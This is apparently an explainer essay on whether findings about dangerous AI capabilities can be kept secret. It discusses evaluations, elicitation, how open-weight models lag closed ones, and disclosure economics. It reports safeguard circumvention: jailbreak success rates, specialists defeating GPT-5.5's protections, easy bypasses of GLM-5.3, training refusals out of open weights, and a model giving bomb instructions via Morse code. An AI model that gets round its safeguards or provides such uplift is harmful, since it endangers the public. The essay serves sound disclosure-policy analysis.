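# Rediscoverability of Dangerous Capability Findings About AI Models

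## The argument that a capability finding cannot be kept secret

A capability finding is a result showing that a particular AI model can, or cannot, do a particular dangerous task, such as breaking into a computer network or helping someone make a biological weapon. Whoever holds a finding has to decide whether to publish it. Secrecy can keep criminals from reading it, but if the model is already on sale or free to download, they can test the model themselves. Rediscovery happens when someone who has not seen a finding reaches it by using the same model or an equally capable one. If rediscovery is quick and easy, keeping the finding secret protects little.

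### Evaluations and what they find

Most findings come from dangerous capability evaluations, which test what harm a model could help somebody do. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a survey that more than a hundred researchers, officials and company staff discussed in May 2026, lists the usual subjects: cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge, manipulation, deception, AI research, and the ability to act without supervision. Some tests are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. Others are red-teaming, in which people try to push the model into harmful behaviour. An uplift study compares a group that has the model with a group that has only its existing tools, and the difference is the uplift.

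In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 primer from the Washington research institute CSIS, Carter Musheno calls a skill a dangerous capability only if it weakens a real obstacle on a believable path to harm, so a high score alone is not enough. By that standard, a useful finding has to name the harm and the kind of person who might attempt it, because the same model can help a novice a great deal and a state laboratory very little.

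Developers test their own models, usually before release. Governments also test models, and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested more than thirty since November 2023. According to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute had until that report shared its results mainly inside government and with AI companies, so secrecy was close to the default. Independent groups also test models and review tests done by others. METR (2025), a non-profit evaluator, reviewed the methods OpenAI had used to test its model gpt-oss for biological, chemical and hacking abilities.

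This invented finding uses biscuits in place of weapons. A testing group gives a model called Wren the ingredient labels of forty commercial biscuits and asks for the recipes, which the bakeries would rather Wren could not work out. Pastry students with a search engine copy four of the forty. With Wren, they copy thirty-one well enough that a tasting panel cannot tell the copies from the originals. The group's write-up contains the result, the forty recipes, the prompts and small program that got good recipes out of Wren, and the panel's verdict on each recipe.

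### How outsiders use a model

Outsiders can use many commercial models only through API access, which means sending requests to the model through an application programming interface (API), a channel through which one program sends requests to another. The model stays on the developer's servers, so the developer can refuse requests, log them, or close the user's account. Safeguards are the measures that control users' access to a model's capabilities: training the model to refuse, filters, monitoring, and checks on who holds an account.

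Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model, because its parameters, the numbers it learned in training, are public. The developer does not see the requests that users send to their own copies. The 2026 *Singapore Consensus* describes the safeguards on such models as relatively easy to remove and the spread of risk after release as irreversible.

Elicitation means getting a model to show the most it can do. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes methods ranging from carefully crafted prompts to external tools, but elicitation can also involve further training. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) describes how OpenAI researchers trained gpt-oss, an open-weight model, to be as dangerous as they could make it. For biology, they collected tasks related to creating threats and rewarded the model for good answers while it browsed the web. For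 hacking, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a practice system. The resulting model still scored below o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below its "High" danger level, and OpenAI counted this in favour of releasing gpt-oss.

A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, a plan of work and checks on its output. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the simple example of a calculator app for a model that is bad at arithmetic. Results can change a lot with the scaffold, so the worst behaviour that evaluators find is only a lower bound on what the model could do. For example, the *Singapore Consensus* (2025) describes a system that reliably gave bomb-making instructions to people who asked in Morse code, which nobody discovered until after the system's release.

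### The argument in premises

The case against keeping capability findings secret goes like this.

1. A capability finding describes an artifact, namely the model.
2. Outsiders can use that artifact, or one equal to it.
3. Using it reveals what is in the finding.
4. So withholding the finding denies outsiders little.

If anyone can open an account with Wren's developer, the testers' silence protects the bakeries only until somebody pastes in a label.

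The design of a secret weapon also describes an object, but the object sits in a guarded building where a foreign engineer cannot test it. Premise 2 is false in this case, and anyone who wants the knowledge has to steal the papers or repeat the research. Even that kind of secret does not last. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) raised the possibility that weapons come in generations and that a country can keep secret only about one generation beyond its enemy's level.

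Peter Swire, a law professor, asked in a 2004 article why programmers insist that there is no security through obscurity while soldiers insist that loose lips sink ships. According to Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, his answer depends largely on how often an attacker can try. A hidden defence works best against a first attack. It helps much less when attackers can probe easily and repeatedly and learn from each attempt, as with Swire's examples of firewalls, encryption algorithms and mass-market software. A public AI model seems to belong clearly in this group, since anyone can ask it a thousand questions in an evening.

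The comparison is limited in two ways. First, a hacker who probes a firewall finds out at once whether the attempt worked, whereas Wren's wrong recipes look just like its right ones. Second, Swire weighed the help that disclosure gives attackers against the help it gives defenders, and the four-line argument addresses only the help to attackers. If the argument works, it shows that silence achieves little, but it doesn't show whether publishing does any good.

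The premises can fail when probing is "impossible, expensive, or pointless", which is when secrecy makes more sense according to *Security by Obscurity*, a post on Swire's article by CITP, a technology policy centre at Princeton.

The public cannot probe a model that its developer has not released or offers only to vetted customers. Premise 2 is then false, at least until other developers' models catch up, and AISI estimates that leading open-weight models are only months behind closed ones on hacking tasks. The premise can also fail less visibly, because evaluators sometimes test the worst case with a "helpful-only" version, which lacks the training that makes a model refuse. If the public can reach only the refusing version, the finding describes a different version from the one outsiders have. With open weights this distinction mostly disappears, because an outsider can train the refusals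 away. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore asks assessors to judge such a model by what a well-resourced outsider could get out of it after further training, and to set a lower danger threshold than for a closed model.

Probing takes a lot of effort when ordinary use does not bring out the capability, either because safeguards hold or because the model needs a good deal of elicitation. Premise 3 fails in these cases. The evidence on how well safeguards hold is mixed. For *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) sent hazardous prompts to eight open-weight models and got unsafe answers 11% of the time. Wrapping the same prompts in known jailbreaks (wordings meant to get around a model's refusals) raised the figure to 19%. So a single message usually gets nothing harmful, even when it uses a jailbreak. Determined crowds do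 much better. The 2026 *Singapore Consensus* cites a competition whose participants found more than 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 commercial systems.

Probing is also of little or no use when the outsider cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one. The problem here goes back to premise 1. The tasting panel's verdicts are in the write-up but were never in Wren, so questioning Wren will not produce them.

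### The four parts of a finding

The premises can hold for one part of a finding and fail for another, so it helps to separate the headline (the model can do this), the specific outputs, the method that produced them, and the confirmation that the outputs are correct.

Bostrom defined an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and could cause harm or enable someone to cause it. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without detailed specifications. His example was the idea of using fission to build a bomb, which may be all the guidance that a well-prepared developer needs. Sometimes just showing that something is possible provides enough guidance. Bostrom set aside how common or serious such harms are,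 and how they compare with the benefits of knowledge, so calling something an information hazard does not settle whether to publish it.

The headline of a capability finding, that a model can do a certain thing, is an idea hazard. It is usually the easiest part to rediscover, since the obvious way to find out whether a model can do something is to ask it to. Publishing the headline may still do harm by drawing people's attention to something they could have found for themselves, which Bostrom called an attention hazard. Publication matters more when the capability appears only after weeks of elicitation, because readers then learn that the effort will succeed. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025), a brief from the large developers' industry body, generally favours publishing high-level findings, except those that confirm a specific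 new biological threat.

The outputs are a data hazard. Anyone with access to Wren can generate more of them, and although the recipes will differ from the testers' recipes, a copycat needs only one that works. Publishing the testers' recipes still adds risk, because a published recipe can be used without Wren. It reaches people whom the developer's filters would have stopped, and people who would never have dared ask under their own name. So for a model behind an API, publishing outputs can undo the safeguards even though the model is public. For an open-weight model, publication saves a copycat only roughly the time and money needed to run it.

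The model contains no record of the method used to elicit a capability, so outsiders have to reinvent it, and opinions differ on how hard that is. The 2025 *Singapore Consensus* says a company might well want to warn others that criminals could use a system, but that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities "could be sensitive to share". *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share with an International Network of AISIs?* (2025) raises the same worry about sharing between governments, since a leak could help malicious people elicit the capabilities being tested.

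People do reinvent methods, though. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023), Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, recalled that chain of thought, the trick of having a model write out its intermediate steps, appeared several times independently within two months of the release of GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. He thought it failed to spread then because few people had access to the model and the trick did not yet work very well. The example shows that a simple trick is hard to keep secret, but it is weaker evidence about a scaffold that took a skilled team months to build.

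A model helps least with confirming that its suggestions work. Bostrom's definition of an information hazard covers only true information, and nobody knows which of a model's suggestions qualify until someone tests them. How much secrecy protects therefore depends on how hard they are to test. A hacker can run a piece of attack code on a practice machine and see whether it works, while checking a biological protocol may take a laboratory, materials and months.

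### Why evaluators withhold findings about public models

Evaluators who keep quiet about a public model can accept all three premises and still reject the conclusion, because the premise that using the model reveals what is in the finding holds whether the discovery takes an afternoon or a year. The rediscovery window is the time between when evaluators make a finding and when outsiders could make it themselves, and silence may be useful during that time.

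A finding can save an attacker time by reducing the number of things to try. It can make up for a lack of skill, since following a method takes less ability than devising one. It can also remove doubt, which may matter as much as the other two. Someone who suspects that a model's advice is bad may never spend the money to act on it. A government institute's statement that the advice is sound gives them more reason to do so, even though the model has not changed.

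Maple and colleagues' test for publishing a detail is whether it would make a weakness appreciably easier or cheaper to exploit, or would only describe it. They applied this test strictly. Although all eight of their models are free to download and all their jailbreaks came from published papers, practitioners' reports and community submissions, they withheld the prompts, the templates, the code and even the names of the attacks, on the grounds that nobody can take back a published result. This is somewhat weaker evidence for the opposing position because they had a second motive. Developers can train their models to pass a benchmark whose prompts are public, which would be a reason for secrecy even without attackers.

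In 2023, METR, then called ARC Evals, published an account of its tests of GPT-4 and Claude without transcripts or details of the agents (models in scaffolds that let them carry out tasks). Christiano, who had helped to start the group, argued that it should eventually be considerably more open. He wrote that developers who underestimate their own systems take too few precautions, and that governments respond to demonstrated capabilities more than to anything else short of a disaster. He estimated that the benefits of sharing were five to ten times the harms, but called this a wild guess. The harm he considered was faster progress in AI, not help to criminals, so his estimate does not apply to evaluators who withhold findings to avoid helping criminals.

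## Establishing who can use the model, and how soon others will match it

Secrecy can protect a finding only while outsiders lack access to the model and to any equally capable one. Whoever holds a finding therefore has to check who can use the model today and estimate when someone will offer an equal one on easier terms. The check takes a few minutes on the developer's website, but the estimate is much harder, and in 2026 the obvious method would have been wrong by months.

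### The ladder of access

Access to AI models works like a ladder with four rungs: the developer's own staff, vetted partners, paying customers, and everybody.

When a developer restricts a model to its own staff, an outsider has to steal it or break into the company to use it. The developer can log every request and turn the model off. Outsiders are unlikely to rediscover a finding by using the model, although a rival may build an equally capable one.

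Some developers also give access to organisations they have vetted. Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk* (Chmura, 2026) describes how the company withheld the model from commercial release and offered it for defensive work through a programme called Project Glasswing, which was meant to give defenders a head start. An outsider can get access only by working for an organisation that qualifies. The developer knows who each partner is and can end the arrangement. Partners can easily rediscover one another's findings, but the developer has already decided to trust them, so the main danger is a leak.

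Almost anyone can pay to use a model through an API, and the price is modest. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, puts the cost of one long simulated attack at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. The developer can refuse requests, close accounts, and tighten the safeguards after release.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can no longer control who uses the model or how, and users pay only for computing. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) spent about $1,000 on computing to have GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, build a working attack on the Firefox browser.

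GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, far too many for a laptop, so many of its users will rent it from a hosting company. The host could keep logs, but a user who objects to that can switch hosts. Smaller models can run without a host. *Open-weight models*, a list of studies by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, includes an August 2025 estimate that models small enough for consumer graphics cards match the best models within a year.

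Access to a model sometimes widens quickly. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai at first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners, in controlled environments. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that after two weeks of safety evaluation with those partners, Z.ai published the weights under a licence that lets anyone use and change them. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, have made registration a lasting requirement for using their models that are best at hacking.

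Z.ai also published the model's scores on two hacking benchmarks, so the main finding was public almost from the start. A partner who discovered something more specific had two weeks at most before the public could look for it too. That is enough time to warn a software company, but probably not for the company to write a fix and get it to all its users.

### Models behind safeguards

Safeguards can keep customers from using all of a model's capabilities, which makes it hard to say who has access to it. For example, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* describes two Anthropic products from November 2026 that share one underlying model. Anyone can buy Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards around hacking and biology. Organisations that do cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2.

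Suppose a tester with access to Mythos 5.2 finds that the model can break into a certain kind of network. Everyone with a Fable account already uses the same underlying model, so only the safeguards keep them from reproducing the finding. In April the public had no version of Mythos Preview, so an outsider had to wait for some other model to match it.

The tester's finding stays out of others' reach until somebody gets past Fable's safeguards or another developer offers an equally capable model with weaker ones. The rediscovery window closes when the first of these happens.

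Testers have got past the safeguards of very capable models. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that, after six hours of work, AISI's researchers could defeat the protections on OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for every malicious hacking request in the test. OpenAI then updated the protections several times, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking the final version. Six hours is very little time, but the researchers were specialists, and the public does not know how the final version would have held up.

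Safeguards also vary a lot between developers. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, tried simple ways to get around GLM-5.3's safeguards and succeeded between 64% and 100% of the time. The same techniques never worked on Claude models with their safeguards on. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai. Their results are also little evidence of what a determined group could do to Claude, because they used only simple techniques. Still, a gap that wide suggests that good safeguards stop casual misuse.

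Even imperfect safeguards give the developer ways to respond to misuse that it would not have with open weights. A customer who tries and fails leaves a record, and the developer can ban the account. If a customer succeeds, the developer may later fix the weakness they used. Someone who wants to use a model for a long criminal project has reason to worry about both the ban and the fix, unless they have a downloaded copy.

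Safeguards don't stop outsiders from reproducing a finding that came from requests the developer allows. This matters a great deal in hacking, because a company testing its own network asks for much the same help as an attacker, and developers want to serve the company. The holder of a finding should therefore check which product the testers used. If they used an ordinary account with all the safeguards on, any customer can do what they did at the developer's listed price. If they used a version with safeguards removed or reduced, outsiders face an extra obstacle, and keeping the finding secret is more valuable.

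Who the finding might help also matters. A barrier that takes specialists six hours to get past may be enough to stop a bored teenager, but it won't stop a state's hacking unit. Safeguards therefore do more to reduce the risk from a finding that a model makes novices dangerous than from a finding that it makes experts faster.

### How far open models trail closed ones

A closed model's safeguards stop mattering once an open model can do the same things, so many people estimate the rediscovery window by how far open models lag behind closed ones. AISI's July 2026 study is the most detailed such estimate for hacking. It compared two open models from Chinese developers, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, with earlier closed models.

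AISI gave the models 70 short tasks, each testing a skill such as reverse engineering (working out how a finished program operates) or cryptography. The easiest suit a technical person with little security training, and the eight hardest require ten or more years of experience. Each model had five attempts at every task, with up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt.

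The researchers also had the models attack simulated networks. The main network, The Last Ones, imitates a company with about 20 machines. An attack on it has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens each.

GLM-5.2 did about as well on the short tasks, at all four levels of difficulty, as the best closed models released four months before it. V4-Pro matched a closed model that was five months older. GLM-5.2 got as far on The Last Ones as Claude Opus 4.5, which was a little less than seven months older. AISI concluded from these results that open models were 4 to 7 months behind closed ones. The lag had been 6 to 10 months in its tests of open models released between January and September 2025.

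The range of 4 to 7 months leaves out V4-Pro's result on The Last Ones. V4-Pro did worse there than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not the best closed model at hacking even when it was new. So on long attacks, V4-Pro was more than seven months behind the best closed models. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence than the short-task results because it has only a few networks. AISI also cannot tell whether a model that stalls lacks hacking skill or loses track of a long plan.

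| Who measured it | What they tested | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, 2025 | Open models of January to September 2025, hacking | 6–10 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, short hacking tasks | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | V4-Pro, short hacking tasks | 5 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, simulated network | just under 7 |
| AISI, July 2026 | V4-Pro, simulated network | more than 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Open models, general ability | about 3 |
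| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open models, general ability | 4 |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Open models, furniture assembly from photos | about 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6–7 |

Differences between the tests partly explain why Epoch AI's figures look inconsistent with one another, and why the later hacking figure seems to contradict AISI's account of a narrowing gap. The four-month figure comes from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The figure of 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3, given in Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, comes from a version of the index for hacking. An open model can be close behind in general and further behind at one skill, as the furniture test also shows.

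The four months are also an average over the leading open models since January 2026, and the lag varies between models. For example, Epoch AI gives the open model Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, a score of 151.6 on the general index. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, so Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind. Kimi K2.6's score is also uncertain, with a range from about 148 to 159, so a single model's lag is not reliable to the nearest month.

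Estimates of the lag also depend on which dates are compared. AISI counts from the closed model's release to the open model's release. Mantell and Stewart (2026) wrote in *The Epoch Brief* on 23 October that the best open model at that time scored about the same at hacking as the top closed models of 6 to 7 months earlier, which would be late March or April. But that open model, GLM-5.3, had been out since August, so its lag by AISI's method would be about four or five months. If Mantell and Stewart's wording is exact, this difference in counting explains most of their apparent disagreement with AISI.

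To estimate when an equal open model is likely to arrive, the holder of a finding needs the lag between a closed model's release and the release of an open model that matches it. Counting back from today instead gives a lag that grows by a day every day until somebody releases a better open model, then drops. The holder should add the release-to-release lag to the closed model's release date, not to the date of the finding. If a tester discovers something three months after the model's release, a lag of 4 to 7 months leaves one to four months before an equal open model is likely to arrive.

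AISI warned that its result could not predict whether open models would repeat the unusually large jump in hacking ability that closed models made in April 2026. Evidence from GLM-5.3 suggests that open models have at least come close. Fasano and colleagues found that it can build complete attacks without help, as Mythos Preview can. Z.ai's own figures, reported by Axios, put it ahead of newer American models on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws. Anthropic and Z.ai both had an interest in a striking result, since Anthropic was warning about GLM-5.3 and Z.ai was promoting it.

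Irregular, an outside security firm, was more reserved. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), GLM-5.3 completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attacks at least once. That was the firm's best result for any open model, but it trailed the leading models. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, had likewise found that GLM-5.2 fell well short of the strongest closed American models.

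The same lag matters more for some findings than for others. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates the length of the hacking tasks that models can finish 80% of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. For the best models, this length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that pace, a model four months behind can handle tasks a little over half as long as the best model can, and one seven months behind can handle tasks a little over a third as long. Models that far behind can still do many short tasks, so a finding about a small, self-contained trick may already be available to anyone with an open model. A finding about a 32-step attack is more likely to stay out of reach for a while.

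The holder of a finding can check this directly, at little cost, by giving the same task to the best open model. AISI estimated that a 100-million-token run would cost $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for V4-Pro, compared with $85 for Claude Opus. On short tasks that both models in a comparison always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task against $15.17 for Opus 4.6, and V4-Pro cost $0.28 against $12.50 for Opus 4.5. AISI based these figures on the developers' advertised prices, and its own costs may have differed because it ran the open models through other companies.

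If the open model succeeds, withholding the headline finding gives no protection. A failure is weaker evidence, because outsiders can put more effort into the model than a quick check involves. AISI, for example, made no special effort to get the most out of the open models it tested, and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result.

### When a rival closed model arrives first

A tester who had discovered on 7 April 2026 that Mythos Preview could carry out a long attack on a company network would have expected outsiders to catch up between October 2026 and February 2027, based on AISI's figure of a 6 to 10 month lag for 2025. But OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public on 23 April, sixteen days after Anthropic's announcement.

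The Decoder reports that in AISI's tests, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time on the hardest short hacking tasks and Mythos Preview 68.6%, a difference within the margin of error. The next best models were GPT-5.4 at 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 48.6%. On The Last Ones, GPT-5.5 completed the whole attack in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 3 of 10. Neither completed Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial control system.

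The lag studies would have misled the tester because they measure how far open models lag behind, and the model that caught up was closed. The Decoder reports that AISI sees hacking skill as a by-product of general improvements in autonomy, reasoning and programming. If that is right, any company near the front will develop it at about the same time, whether or not it is trying to. One case cannot show how long others usually take to catch up, but anyone with a finding about a restricted model should first ask what the other leading developers are about to release.

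The Decoder went too far in taking the results to suggest that Anthropic could have skipped its extra caution. GPT-5.5 came with safeguards, and OpenAI could monitor what its customers did, so for many outsiders its release did not amount to free use of the same ability. The situation had changed a lot for the tester with the finding, though, because the headline, that an AI model can take over a simulated company network, now described a model on public sale.

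AISI later tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. That difference is weak evidence, because with so few attempts two equally good models would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. But the newer version also completed Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI notes that capability can jump notably without a new model release. A finding should therefore name the exact version tested, since GPT-5.5 could match one version of Mythos Preview and still fall short of the next.

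These tests had no defenders, no alarms and no penalty for conspicuous activity, so they show what the models could do to a poorly protected network. This weakens any claim about attacks on a well-defended bank. It does not much affect the comparison between the models, because both had the same advantages.

### Why biology needs its own estimate

AISI states that its study covers only hacking and supports no conclusions about other capabilities. There are good reasons not to extend its findings to biology.

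A model's skill at hacking grows out of its skill at programming, which nearly every developer wants for commercial reasons. Knowledge useful for making a biological weapon depends more on which scientific texts a developer includes in training, and a developer can leave out the most dangerous ones. An open model might therefore lag further behind closed models in biology than in hacking. It might also lag less, if the developers of closed models remove those texts and the open model's developer does not.

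The lag is also harder to measure in biology. A computer can check whether a model has broken into a practice machine, so AISI can run hundreds of attempts and count the successes. Written biology questions are also easy to mark, but a good mark doesn't establish that the model would help anyone at a laboratory bench. Two models with equal marks could differ greatly in how much they help.

Who can use a dangerous capability also depends on a model's safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports tests by SaferAI, a non-profit, in which GLM-5.2 was a few months behind the best closed models on both hacking and biology tasks and refused none of the tasks. An outsider who faces strong biology safeguards on the best closed model may already get more help from a weaker open model that answers everything. Someone with a biology finding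 should therefore run the same test on the strongest open models instead of assuming that the four- or seven-month lag from the hacking studies applies.

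## Estimating the chance that others will find the same thing

Someone with access to the right model may still never ask it the question that reveals a dangerous capability. Keeping a finding secret prevents only the harm that publication would add, so whoever holds it has to estimate how likely outsiders are to find the same thing, and how soon.

### A formula for the value of secrecy

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out this reasoning for AI research in general. It responds to an argument about GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019 while withholding its larger versions. Two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that a malicious group could easily do the same and that withholding the model was futile.

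Shevlane and Dafoe call what an attacker would learn anyway counterfactual possession. An attacker might make the discovery independently or hear of it from other attackers, and the likelier this is, the less publication matters. Defenders may also know already, or may learn something from publication that lets them prevent harm. Shevlane and Dafoe made the argument in words, but it fits on one line:

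Value of secrecy = H × (P₁ − P₀) − D × (Q₁ − Q₀)

P₁ is the chance that a harmful actor has the finding, in a form they can use, if its holder publishes it. P₀ is the chance that they have it if the holder keeps quiet. H is the extra harm they would do with it. Q₁ and Q₀ are the same two chances for defenders, and D is the harm they would prevent with it. All four chances refer to the same fixed period, such as 90 days or a year.

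Suppose a copycat with Wren's biscuit recipes would cost the bakeries £100,000, and the bakeries could save £30,000 by rewording their labels if they knew about the problem. If the testers publish, the copycat has an 80% chance of getting the recipes and the bakeries have a 90% chance of hearing the news. If the testers keep quiet, the copycat has a 10% chance of working the recipes out and the bakeries have a 20% chance of noticing the problem. Secrecy prevents £70,000 of expected harm but loses £21,000 of expected savings, a net benefit of £49,000. Now suppose Wren becomes popular and the copycat's chance without publication rises to 60%. Secrecy then prevents only £20,000 of expected harm and still loses £21,000 of expected savings, so the testers should publish.

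The gap between P₁ and P₀ varies between actors. Shevlane and Dafoe expect it to be widest in a "Goldilocks zone" of people who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. A state's hacking unit might have a 90% chance of reaching a finding alone and 95% with publication. A novice might go from 0% to 5%, because they cannot understand what they read. A moderately skilled criminal might go from 10% to 70%. An estimate based only on the state or only on the novice would therefore understate how much publication matters. Ready-made code extends the zone towards novices.

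Evaluators must also decide whether P₀ should include the chance that another evaluator will publish the same finding. Shevlane and Dafoe would leave it out. They want researchers to ask what the whole field should decide, since otherwise everyone can publish on the grounds that someone else is about to. This is a good rule among evaluators who might all follow it, but it is less convincing when the other party has announced a publication date or would never agree to hold back, because the finding will then come out whatever the first evaluator does.

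### Rediscovery rates for software flaws before 2026

Researchers have measured something close to P₀ for software flaws. This mattered to governments because they keep some flaws secret to use for spying, which leaves their own citizens exposed if someone else finds the same flaws.

In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND Corporation study, Ablon and Bogart (2017) used records from a private group that finds flaws and writes exploits, which are programs that take advantage of those flaws. The records covered more than 200 exploits from 2002 to 2016, all using zero-day flaws, meaning flaws with no public fix. Ablon and Bogart checked which flaws had since become public through somebody else. In a typical year, this happened to 5.76% of the flaws in the group's stock. The figure was 0.87% over 90 days and 40% over the whole 14 years.

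In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) counted duplicate reports instead. They looked for flaws reported by two separate parties in more than 2,600 records, mostly of severe flaws, from the Chrome and Firefox browsers, the Android phone system and OpenSSL, a library that encrypts web traffic. Their first version, from July 2017, put the rate at 15% to 20% a year. They lowered it that October after finding that some of Chrome's "duplicates" came from Google's own automatic testing or from one person reporting twice. The revised rate is 12.7% overall, with 10.8% for Chrome, 14.0% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. The rate for OpenSSL was only 3.5%, but its records are unreliable. For example, they list only one finder for Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw that two parties found within days of each other.

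| Study | Flaws | Found again within 90 days | Found again within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablon and Bogart | One private group's exploits | 0.87% | 5.76% |
| Herr and colleagues | Chrome, severe flaws | 9.5% | 10.2% |
| Herr and colleagues | Android, severe flaws | 20.2% | 21.9% |

The annual rates differ by a factor of two to four, and the 90-day rates by a factor of eleven to twenty-three, partly because the two studies measured different things. Ablon and Bogart measured how often the public found flaws that one skilled private group already knew about, while Herr and colleagues measured how often any two parties found the same flaw. The private group also chose flaws that were useful for attacks and may have looked for them in unusual ways. Many of the people reporting flaws in Chrome were paid by companies to look and used similar tools, including fuzzers, which feed a program random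 data until it crashes.

Each method can also miss rediscoveries. RAND counted a flaw as rediscovered only once it became public, so its data would not include one that a foreign intelligence service had found and kept secret. The dataset was small, with reliable dates for only 127 exploits. Herr and colleagues could see duplicates only between the first report and the release of a fix, because people have little reason to report a flaw after that. They thought their own figures were probably too low.

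The Chrome and Android rates are the better guide for a finding about a popular public model, because many people are examining the same product. RAND's rate fits a finding that took a specialist team and an unusual method. Both sets of rates come from a time when people searched by hand or with fuzzers, and many more people are searching now. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language models' abilities to find and fix flaws, counted 10,326 people and groups named as finders in public records from January to October 2026, compared with 3,987 a year earlier. First-time finders received 70% of the credits.

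### Many people searching with the same models

When somebody reports a software flaw privately, the maintainers usually work on it under embargo, meaning everyone involved keeps it secret until a fix is ready. The practice assumes that nobody else is likely to find the flaw in the meantime. In April 2026, maintainers began to question that assumption on oss-security, a mailing list about open-source security. One of them, Jeremy Stanley, wrote of being tempted to assume that others could easily find any flaw found through research with a language model, and to give up on embargoes for such flaws.

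Bachmeyer (2026) argues in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that a model will give similar results to anyone who asks a similar question, so maintainers should treat the flaws it finds as already public. Embargoes can also delay the fix, since maintainers have to work in private. An honest second finder will send the maintainers a duplicate report, but a malicious one will attack someone while the flaw is still under embargo.

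Others in the discussion had seen duplicates. Lang (2026), who works on encryption software at Red Hat, wrote that several independent groups using language models had reported the same flaw during a single embargo. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a Linux kernel maintainer who posts as Greg KH (2026), wrote that different groups were reporting the same flaws within the few days it took to get a fix accepted. Bagnall (2026), who works on the file-sharing software Samba, estimated that "maybe a third" of its valid security flaws were reported more than once, while the invalid reports were each wrong in a different way.

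One participant, posting from the sales address of a company called ROI AI, disagreed, saying it had reported about a dozen flaws to a large project and nobody had called any of them a duplicate. At Samba's rate, twelve reports would include no duplicates less than 1% of the time, so this would be strong evidence of a lower rate if the project had checked every report. Bachmeyer pointed out that many maintainers no longer reply to bad reports written by AI, so the lack of a reply is only weak evidence that a flaw was new.

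Bagnall also raised a reason to keep some secrecy. Language models make it easier to turn a published fix into an attack, so it matters more that everyone installs the fix at the same time. Ament and colleagues later showed that such attacks are practical by using an open-weight model and public fixes to attack Firefox. An embargo may therefore still let several suppliers release their fixes together, even if it no longer hides the flaw from other finders.

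One striking case of quick rediscovery is CVE-2026-43284, a flaw in the Linux kernel's code for encrypted network traffic. A finder who uses the name V4bel reported it to the kernel's security team on 30 April 2026. Nine hours later, Kuan-Ting Chen reported it too, with a program that reproduced it. Reconix, a security company, compiled this timeline from V4bel's write-up and the public mailing-list archives.

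This case is weaker evidence than it looks because, according to the timeline, a proposed fix for the flaw also went up on a public mailing list on 30 April. The timeline describes Chen's report as independent, and nine hours is a short time to spot a fix, understand it and write a working demonstration. But because a fix was public that day, it is hard to tell whether both people found the flaw from scratch or one of them had a hint. The timeline also doesn't mention whether either finder used a language model.

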